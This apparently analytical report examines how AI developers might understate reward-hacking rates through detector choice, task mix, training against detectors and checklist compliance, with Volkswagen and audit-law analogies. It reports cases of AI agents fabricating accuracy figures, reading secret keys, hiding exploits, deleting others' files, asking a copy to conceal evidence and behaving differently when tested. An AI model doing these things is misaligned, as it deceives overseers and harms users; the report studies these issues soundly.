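Once a developer has changed its definition several times, the direction of the changes can help show whether it is gaming the definition. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the reported rate of reward hacking, five in a row would all lower it only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). An honest developer's rate will also fall each time if it starts with a very broad definition and gradually removes false alarms, but it should be able to show the false alarms it removed.

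Repo 105 does badly on all four. Lehman's use of it rose at the end of each quarter, Lehman explained it internally as a way to meet balance sheet targets and didn't tell investors about it, and the accounting treatment served only to make leverage look lower. California's replacement of disengagement reports is more mixed. The DMV consulted publicly for over a year, gave its reasons, and added new categories of event when it removed precautionary takeovers. But companies no longer have to report those takeovers, so the public can't continue the old series or work out how much of any future improvement comes from the new definition.

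## Choosing a lenient detector or an easy set of tasks

A developer can also keep its definition of reward hacking and change how it looks for cases. It can use a detector that misses more of them, give the model easier tasks, or run fewer tests. The published definition still looks sound, so outsiders have to examine how the developer tests for reward hacking to notice the change.

### How a detector's errors change the rate

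A detector's sensitivity is the share of real hacks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent runs that it leaves alone. If the true rate is p, the sensitivity is Se and the specificity is Sp, the reported rate r is

r = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The first part is the hacks that the detector catches, and the second is the innocent runs that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a model hacks in 20% of runs. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 gives a reported rate of 18% + 1.6% = 19.6%. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.999 gives 6% + 0.08%, or about 6.1%.

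A developer could defend the second detector persuasively. Nearly 99% of the runs it flags are real hacks, compared with 92% for the first detector, so the developer could truthfully say that the second detector's alerts are more reliable. The developer could also point out that engineers stop reading alerts that are often wrong. Readers would not learn from either statement that the detector misses 70% of hacks.

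Many detectors give each run a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in computer systems, uses GPT-6 Astra to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run that scores at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, such as looking for solution files, even if this didn't affect the result. A run that scores at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, such as a temporary fix meant to satisfy the checks, and as a successful exploit if it also earns the reward. A developer could publish only the smallest of these three counts.

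Counting only successful hacks can give a much lower total than counting every attempt. Rogero describes Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research test. The review found two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover the answer key, so counting only successes gives 2 cases instead of 18.

A detector can also miss hacks because it checks the wrong part of a run. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs. The agents usually did some legitimate work before exploiting a weakness partway through, so neither scanning the starting files nor checking the final answer would have caught it. In a run that Thaman describes, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy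 figures. The submission passed every automated check, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed it.

Developers also differ in how thoroughly they check for reward hacking. *Tmax* (2026), a report on training command-line agents, describes a "light check" that found two clear cases. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's own code, and called this cheating as it did so. The report discloses how limited the check was. A light check costs less than a thorough one, so a developer could end up with a flatteringly low count just by saving money.

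### Correcting for a detector's errors

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that rearranges the formula to find the true rate:

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the second detector, this gives (0.0608 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.3 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0598 / 0.299 = 0.2, the original 20%. If developers published the sensitivity and specificity of their detectors, anyone could correct for a lenient one.

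The correction fails when nobody knows the detector's sensitivity. With the same specificity, a reported rate of 6.1% implies a true rate of about 7% if the sensitivity is 0.9, 20% if it is 0.3, and 60% if it is 0.1. A developer can review the flagged runs, which are usually few, to estimate what fraction are false positives. To estimate the sensitivity, it also has to find hacks that the detector missed, by searching many unflagged runs with a better method.

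Another approach is to plant loopholes in tasks that leave a recognisable trace when used. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* because, they argue, the field lacks reliable ways to measure reward hacking at scale. The evaluator can then identify any use of a planted loophole with little doubt. This gives good evidence about those loopholes, but a detector that catches every use of them may still miss a cheat that nobody thought to plant.

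### What no detected cases can show

A developer may report that it found no reward hacking at all. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs contain no hacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a true rate of roughly

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean result in 100 runs is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 20 runs, the limit is about 14%. A developer that wants to report zero has a reason to stop early.

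These limits assume a perfect detector. If the detector catches only 30% of hacks, the limit becomes 3/(0.3n), or 10/n, so detecting no hacks in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 10%.

The runs also have to be independent. Thaman reports a rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model in that study attempted 40 separate tasks, which alone would give a limit of about 7%, and 35 chains of one to seven linked tasks. Counting every task in every chain brings the total to 180 and lowers the limit to about 1.7%. But tasks in the same chain provide less information than the same number of separate tasks, because they share a starting point and depend on one another. The right limit is probably between 1.7% and 7%.

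Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the classifier had not flagged and found no missed hacks, but by the same arithmetic, up to about 6% of such runs could still contain them. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of all runs and, as in Thaman's sample, 94% of those are real hacks. It has then caught hacks in 4.7% of all runs. If it also missed hacks in 6% of the remaining 95%, another 5.7% of all runs would contain hacks, and its sensitivity would be only about 0.45. An audit of 50 unflagged runs can't rule that out. Thaman also warns that future models may cheat in new ways that the classifier's rules don't capture.

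### Easy, hard and impossible tasks

Choosing easier tasks can lower a model's true rate of reward hacking on the test, because a model gains little by cheating on problems it can easily solve but may have no other way to score when it is stuck. Correcting for the detector's errors won't undo this, because the rate itself has changed.

A model might hack in 1% of easy tasks, 15% of hard ones and 60% of impossible ones. Its overall hacking rate would be 2.85% on a test with 90% easy, 9% hard and 1% impossible tasks, but 18.4% on a test with 40% easy, 40% hard and 20% impossible tasks. Even a perfect detector would produce these two figures, because only the mix of tasks differs.

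ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in October 2025, uses only the last kind. Its written instructions conflict with its tests, as *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) explains, so every pass is a hack and the evaluator needs no judge to identify it. This solves much of the detection problem but reveals little about how models behave on tasks they could complete honestly. Thaman's benchmark tests whether models take shortcuts on such tasks.

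Task difficulty appears to affect how often models reward hack. In chains of five tasks, Thaman (2026) found an average exploit rate of 2.3% on small, simple tasks and 8.1% on longer, more complex ones. Thaman interprets this to mean that the training of commercial models suppresses reward hacking only while honest solutions remain manageable.

Exploit rates depend on how many opportunities to cheat the tasks offer, as well as on how difficult they are. When Thaman closed some of the loopholes, for instance by removing access to the grader's files, exploit rates fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, with no loss of correct answers, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. OpenAI's o3, which had copied its answers from one of those files, solved the same task honestly once it could no longer access the file. Customers with similar protections would benefit too, but the model would still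 copy from an answer file if a customer left one accessible.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) takes the opposite approach, planting shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Across seven agents, a judge classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, and reminding the agents that their results had to be valid lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The paper describes its result as a lower bound on how often agents reward hack when they have the opportunity. This bound does not apply to ordinary work, where shortcuts may be rarer or harder to find.

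The developer can also choose how a task is worded. Rogero reproduces results from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), in which a model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was the same with "Please do not cheat" added, 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 70% when it was asked not to reward hack. In the chess experiments with GPT-6 Astra, small changes in wording had much larger effects, so a developer can't assume that a prompt is neutral, or that a prompt that works on a test will work elsewhere.

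A test is most relevant to a customer when its mix of tasks resembles the customer's own work. The developer usually has the best information about that work because it can see how people use its models. An outsider who suspects that a test is too easy may have no usage data to compare it with.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat cheating can also change their measure of a model's capability. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

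METR (2026) found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

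METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

Each method makes a questionable assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol couldn't do those tasks honestly, although it may have cheated on tasks it could do. Counting it as success treats an answer obtained by cheating as proof of skill. Discarding the runs would be reasonable if Sol had cheated at random, but if models cheat more when they are stuck, the remaining tasks are easier for them than the full set. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about Sol's limits. The upper end of the resulting interval,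 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR declined to call any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The choice of method changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and the highest estimate was far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats.

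A less careful evaluator, or a developer testing its own model, could have published only one number and described its method accurately in a footnote. It could have chosen the time horizon of 270 hours to impress customers, or the one of 11.3 hours to reassure a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. The conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared.

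OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review didn't change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

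### Gray Swan's tracker

A public test that applies the same tasks and detector to every company removes some of a developer's choices. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, does this for 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the reward hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

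Its broad definition of reward hacking covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Many people would call that careless or destructive before calling it reward hacking.

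| Model or group | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but differences near the top are less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If Gray Swan had run each of the 25 scenarios five times, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be a single hack in 125 runs, and its underlying rate could be over 4%. The actual calculation must be more complicated, since 62.8% of 125 is not a whole number. Gray Swan may have run several variants of some scenarios or averaged across environments. Repeating a scenario also shows more about that scenario than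 about situations the test leaves out.

A single average hides which kinds of hack a model commits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, argues that exploiting visible tests, manipulating the software around a task and neglecting unmeasured quality are distinct problems that evaluators should not pool into one rate. Two models with a 10% hacking rate could pose very different risks if one hard-codes answers and the other deletes colleagues' files. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment for free, so readers can at least see the results that make up the average.

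Gray Swan's business gives some reason for caution. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises a product that compares a model with its competitors before release. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the laboratories that use Gray Swan's services. OpenAI's models did best on the reward hacking test, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as the Forbes article notes.

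There is no evidence that these ties affected the results. Google and xAI, whose models came last, are also clients, so a wish to please clients can't explain the ranking by itself. Google's newest models did best on the tracker's test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, according to iAfrica. Developers who buy private evaluations may still learn more about how Gray Swan designs its tests, and get better at those tests than at avoiding reward hacking in general.

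Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Such a race would encourage developers to reduce reward hacking, but also to concentrate on whatever the tracker measures. A future score near zero could therefore mean less than the same score does today.

### Training against a known test

Developers often train a model to avoid reward hacking and then measure the result themselves. NIST notes that developers have described efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking during training and to evaluate and reduce it in released models. Developers ought to fix the cheating they find, but if they use the same test or detector to train the model and to measure the result, training favours any change that avoids detection, including changes that leave the cheating in place.

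Suppose a model hacks in 20% of runs, crudely in 15% and subtly in 5%. The detector catches 90% of crude hacks and 10% of subtle ones and never flags an innocent run, so the reported rate is 13.5% + 0.5% = 14%. The developer then trains the model against this detector. Some hacking shifts from crude to subtle, so crude hacks fall to 3% of runs and subtle hacks rise to 12%. The true rate falls by a quarter, to 15%, while the reported rate falls by almost three quarters, to 2.7% + 1.2% = 3.9%.

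This also makes the Rogan–Gladen correction fail. The detector's sensitivity was 0.7 (14/20) before training, so someone who used that figure afterwards would estimate a true rate of 3.9%/0.7, or about 5.6%. But training changed which hacks occur, and the detector now catches only 26% of them. Sensitivity depends on the model as well as the detector, so a developer needs to measure it again after each round of training.

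The numbers are invented, but experiments have found the underlying effect. Rogero reports that when developers use monitors of a model's written reasoning in its training, the model can learn to obscure its reasoning while still hacking. Rogero also describes an Anthropic experiment in which training on human feedback removed misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer that tested the model mainly in conversation would have seen a larger improvement than customers using it for coding would have.

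In the example, the true rate falls along with the reported rate, and nothing here shows that reported falls are usually false. A developer can make a stronger case that a fall is real by testing the model with a detector and tasks that were not used in training.

### Disputes over developers' alignment tests

Critics extend this concern to alignment tests in general, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and its written reasoning may not show that it has recognised the test. A good result could therefore mean that the model generally behaves as intended, or only that it did so because it recognised the test.

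For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, even though it showed more signs of recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that similar scores are a sign of losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. He thinks GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests without saying so. He credits OpenAI with reporting some of the unwelcome results plainly, and accepts that for now monitors could still catch some sabotage if they see both a model's reasoning and its actions.

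Another criticism is that developers may fix the behaviour that attracted attention and leave related behaviour in place. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI later tested whether models would try to get an extra answer planted in the software around that benchmark's problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In more realistic work settings, Astra still misbehaved at a third to a half of Sol's rate.

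One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had trained Astra to avoid one conspicuous kind of cheating, if Astra had recognised the planted answer as a trap, or if OpenAI had worked hardest on the most dangerous behaviour, which would have been a reasonable priority. Halving the rate of misbehaviour in realistic settings is also a substantial improvement. The results suggest that the zero rate is a poor guide to Astra's behaviour in other situations, but they don't show that Astra was only pretending to behave.

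When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both described the tests as artificial and not necessarily representative of real use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic added that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools. A developer that used such a setup without disclosing its limits could present a rival's poor result as a fair comparison.

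METR's view of Sol shows that a low rate can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported this, because more serious problems would then probably have been found too. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

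A developer could fairly object that it gains little by improving its model if a high rate of misbehaviour counts against it and a low rate looks suspicious. METR responds that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the two explanations of a low rate apart, and that a traditional evaluation before release can't provide this. METR also praises OpenAI for not training against Sol's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

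Records of ordinary use show the model doing real work, on tasks the developer didn't choose to produce a particular result. Rogero describes a study of real coding sessions in which the research organisation Transluce looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. In one collection of sessions, nearly 2% contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Finding such cases still requires a detector, and its sensitivity is usually unknown.

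### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company deliberately making its product behave differently under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 of the company's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

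The emissions limit and the laboratory's instruments were sound, but the car's software could detect the test conditions, so the test's sensitivity to the excess pollution was close to zero. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and paid a fine of $2.8 billion.

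An AI developer could in principle do something similar by training a model to behave well whenever it sees signs of a particular benchmark. No public evidence shows that any developer has done so. Engineers would have to conspire to do it, and one of them might reveal it. A developer can get a milder version of the same result without a conspiracy by choosing easy tasks.

The analogy with Volkswagen does not extend to intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote instructions for cheating, which investigators could find in the software. An AI model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them because its training happened to reward this, even if everyone at the company wanted it to behave consistently. There may be no code or email that shows a decision to deceive. The developer still benefits from the lower reported rate, but a rule against deliberate deception might not apply, and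 SB 53 exempts false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

The developer's knowledge when it published the rate would then matter more than how the behaviour arose. If a company has good evidence that its model cheats less when it recognises a test, publishing the test result without mentioning this is much closer to what Volkswagen did than publishing it with that disclosure. OpenAI is in the better position because it has made disclosures about test recognition, although readers can't work out from them how far to adjust its numbers.

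Outsiders also have a harder job checking AI models than the West Virginia researchers had checking cars. An instrument can measure nitrogen oxides on a motorway as well as in a laboratory. To check how a model behaves outside tests, an outsider needs access to real work, which is often confidential, and then has to decide which of the model's actions count as reward hacking.

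## Completing the checklist without changing the behaviour

A regulator that can't easily check how a model behaves can instead check what its developer does about reward hacking, such as whether it has a written policy, someone in charge and a way of finding cases. A developer can meet these rules by box-ticking, which means producing the required documents or procedures without achieving the intended result. The developer does what the rule requires, so box-ticking, unlike creative compliance, doesn't depend on a gap in the rule. It can also happen in good faith, since staff may work hard on a procedure without anyone finding out whether it reduces reward hacking.

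No public evidence shows an AI developer completing the steps required by a rule on reward hacking without changing the behaviour the rule targets. The evidence on how this happens comes from auditing, American employment law and a New York City law on hiring software.

### Power's audit society

Auditors once dealt mainly with companies' accounts. From the early 1980s, medical, environmental, teaching, quality and many other kinds of audit also appeared in Britain and North America. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control.

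An auditor can't watch every operation or lecture, and may lack the expertise to judge them. Power's central observation is that auditors therefore mostly check an organisation's system for controlling its work, and look much less at the work itself. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) explains that an organisation without such a system has to build one, so it changes itself to become auditable. For example, a university that has to show it teaches well might introduce feedback forms, a teaching committee and an annual report. An auditor can then confirm that students filled in the forms, the committee met and the report came out on time, without hearing a lecture.

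Power thought audits could fail in two opposite ways. One is decoupling, in which an organisation keeps its formal policies separate from what it does in practice. For example, lecturers teach as before while an administrator fills in the audit forms. The other is colonisation, in which the values of the audit displace the aims of the work, as when lecturers start to plan their courses around whatever the forms measure.

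Decoupling and colonisation could both happen at an AI developer. Under decoupling, a compliance team would write reports on reward hacking that the engineers training the model never read. If colonisation happened instead, the engineers would read the reports and come to see fewer flagged runs as the goal, which could lead them to train the model against the detector. This would change the model's behaviour, but it might do so by teaching the model to cheat in subtler ways.

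The idea of decoupling goes back to a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because people expect them to. These structures bring legitimacy, but they can conflict with each other and with getting the work done. Organisations cope by keeping the structures apart from daily work, inspecting that work lightly and trusting staff to do it well. The people who write a decoupled policy may therefore believe in it, so the policy is not necessarily a lie.

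Power also draws on later work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who describe a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation carries out its policy in full but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. This may be the greater risk for reward hacking. A developer could run its detector on every task, as its policy promises, and still have a model that cheats as often as before.

Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, acknowledges critics' objection that he had not explained how these effects persist and spread. He answers that people who produce audit records every day gradually come to treat the records as the facts of performance, even if they know how much the records leave out, and then extend the same methods to new areas. This theory would need testing in particular organisations. A medical audit and a financial audit may also have little in common beyond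 the name. Management audits arrived unevenly in Britain's council-run children's homes in the 1990s, and staff kept much of their old independence, so organisations don't always fit neatly into decoupling or colonisation.

Power himself now denies that auditing is inherently harmful. An audit can draw attention within an organisation to a value that would otherwise be overlooked. A safety team that can cite a figure for reward hacking from an official report may get engineers' time more easily than one that can only say it is worried.

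### Do compliance programmes change conduct?

Under US federal guidelines, a company convicted of a crime can get a lighter sentence if it had an effective compliance programme, and its failure to prevent that particular crime does not by itself show that the programme was ineffective. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that such rules assume these programmes reduce misconduct, with little evidence that they do. The outward signs of a good programme are easy to copy, and after an offence a court can rarely tell whether the programme ever worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a programme as protection. Honest companies have to buy one too, because courts treat companies without one harshly when something goes wrong.

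Ethics codes are the cheapest kind of programme, and over 90% of Fortune 500 companies reported having one. Krawiec cites Mark Schwartz's interviews with 57 employees of four large Canadian companies. They overwhelmingly said the codes had not changed their behaviour, and some had never consulted theirs. But people may be poor judges of what changes their behaviour, and an employee who was never tempted to take a bribe would give the same answer about a good code. Other studies do find a link between codes and conduct. Krawiec gives them less weight because many relied on opinions or imaginary dilemmas, but she concedes that many studies that found no link have similar flaws.

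Krawiec found only three large studies of the compliance measures that the sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that they deter lawbreaking. In one, Marie McKendall and colleagues compared companies' compliance programmes with their breaches of workplace safety law. The programmes made no difference to breaches overall, and companies with more of the recommended measures had more wilful and repeated breaches. The researchers speculated that companies might use the measures to hide managers' involvement or limit their own liability. Companies that expected legal trouble may also have adopted more of the measures, which would produce the same correlation even if the measures didn't cause any breaches.

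Of these cases, diversity training most resembles staff training on reward hacking. Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn reviewed 20 studies and found that the training often made participants more aware of the issues. They found little evidence that it changed attitudes or behaviour, and thought it too early for general conclusions.

These studies are over twenty years old, and a lack of good evidence that programmes work is weaker than evidence that they don't. Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere and may use their programmes well. But companies still don't seem to know what their programmes achieve. Langevoort (2016), in *Cultures of Compliance*, quotes a compliance officer who knew the company had a sizeable programme but added, "We just don't know if it works." Langevoort also recalls that Intel won praise for its pioneering antitrust programme and was in serious antitrust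 trouble soon afterwards.

Some evidence points the other way. Susan Sturm studied how Deloitte & Touche, Intel and Home Depot tried out their own ways of reducing discrimination, and concluded that successful solutions have to come from inside a company and fit its workplace. Krawiec disputes only how far Sturm's results apply elsewhere. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in India that changed how pollution auditors were paid. Afterwards, their reports became more accurate and factories polluted less. Audits can evidently change conduct, but the existence of an audit or programme is weak evidence that it has.

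### How a company's practice becomes the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how a procedure can come to satisfy the law whether or not it works. In her account, a legislature passes a vague rule, such as a ban on discrimination, and companies respond with visible structures, such as policies and complaint procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers advise other companies that the law requires these structures, until nearly every large employer has them. Judges then treat the structures as evidence that an employer obeyed the law. As a result, the companies that the law regulates help determine what it requires.

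Krawiec's account of harassment cases illustrates the last of these steps. In 1998, the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence when a supervisor created a hostile workplace without their knowledge. The employer had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. The Court never said that having a policy was enough to prove reasonable care.

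Some lower courts came close to saying so. In a 2002 case, a federal appeals court ruled for an employer that had an anti-harassment policy, a two-hour training session and a complaint procedure that the employee had not used. In a 2000 case, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court held that the company did not know of the harassment, because she had not used the channels named in its policy. According to Krawiec, neither ruling depended on evidence that the procedures reduced harassment.

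The same could happen to a rule on reward hacking. Suppose a statute requires developers to take "reasonable measures" against it. The largest developers each write a policy, appoint an officer and install a detector, and consultants sell this package to everyone else. A court deciding what "reasonable" means will probably look at what the industry does. A developer with the whole package could then comply even if its model hacks in 20% of runs, while one that cut the rate to 2% without appointing an officer might have to defend itself. Unlike narrowing, which changes what counts as reward hacking, this process changes what counts as obeying a rule against it. It can happen without any company planning it. SB 53 leaves some room for this because it refers to the industry's agreed best practices.

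Edelman's account doesn't fit every case. Krawiec notes that many employers failed to persuade courts that their policies showed good faith. In 1989, an appeals court held that Twentieth Century Fox's compliance programme, "however extensive", did not protect the company when its employees broke the law. Deference can also be reasonable, since a judge usually has no measure of how common harassment is in a workplace, and a serious complaint procedure is relevant evidence. Edelman's account works best for vague rules, because companies have less say in what a precise rule means. We can only guess whether courts would treat AI developers as they have treated employers.

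### New York City's law on hiring software

New York's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a useful precedent because it made companies responsible for auditing an algorithm. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The law applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city. Each year, they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and race and must publish the results. They must also tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

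The auditor reports an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 50% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 0.72. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.72, or even 0.3. The idea was that applicants would avoid biased employers, who would then choose fairer tools.

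The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Coverage therefore depends partly on how an employer uses the software. If an employer gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 30% to an interview and 30% to experience, the tool is covered. If the employer weights the three equally and never lets the score overrule the others, the tool isn't covered, although many of the same people would probably get the jobs. Outsiders can't see which weights an employer uses. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that an earlier version of the law covered most such tools and that the scope changed late in drafting.

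In the autumn of 2023, the students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time had published 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

The researchers could not conclude that most employers were breaking the law. An employer that had published nothing might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law did not cover the way it used one, and in either case it might have had no duty to publish. It might also have complied by emailing its notices to applicants or by posting its audit somewhere obscure. But it could have been in breach if it was unaware of the law, was waiting for an auditor, or had paid for an audit and kept the results private. The researchers call this situation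 "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell whether the others are in breach.

Again, the researchers could not see the denominator, which is how many of the 267 employers used covered tools. Fourteen employers published an audit, which could be all of those using such tools or, if 200 used them, only 7%.

Employers' own answers did not settle the matter. Of the 26 that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed its tool fell outside the law. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that only applicants received.

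Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test, and some said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. That might be a rational choice, because a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost the client far more than the maximum fine of about $547,500 a year. This pattern is what one would expect if employers published only favourable results, but the researchers could not prove that they did. An AI developer that had to publish its rate of reward hacking would face a similar choice if it feared lawsuits over a high rate.

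A state review in December 2025 called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, where the city's own staff had found one. The breaches are only potential because the auditors were also judging from outside, but the gap suggests the city could have learned more from the same companies.

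According to a summary of the review reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), city staff had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Enforcement depended largely on complaints, and an applicant who never learns that software screened her has little reason to complain. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city has accepted most of the review's recommendations.

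The law did change some conduct. One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York City jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers pulling back in a similar way. Nobody knows whether this made hiring fairer, because the law doesn't require anyone to audit the people who read applications in place of the tools.

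SB 53's incident reports could also produce null compliance. If no developer reports that a model deceived it, the public won't know whether no model did or developers decided that the cases they saw fell outside the definition.

### A hypothetical five-item checklist

Suppose a regulator gives developers a checklist on reward hacking with five items: a written policy, a named officer, a detector in use, staff training and an annual review. A company whose coding agent hacks in 20% of its runs can honestly complete all five items without lowering that rate.

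The policy might say that the company does not tolerate reward hacking and works to prevent it. This doesn't require engineers to do anything specific, and Schwartz's interviews suggest that some of them may never read it. To show that the policy made a difference, the company would have to test models from before and after it on the same tasks, with the same definition and detector. With 1,000 runs each, a fall in the rate of reward hacking from 20% to 15% is unlikely to be chance, but a fall to 19% could easily be. Even a clear fall might have another cause, so the company should also be able to say what its engineers did differently.

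Appointing an officer is only useful if that person has the power to act. The company could give the title to a lawyer who receives a quarterly summary and cannot delay a release. There is especially little evidence on this item, because McKendall and colleagues' study covered all of the recommended measures except a named person in charge. Better evidence would be a record of each release decision, with the measured rate at the time, the officer's advice, and the company's response. The record has to include the rates because a lack of objections could mean either that the models were good or that the officer was weak.

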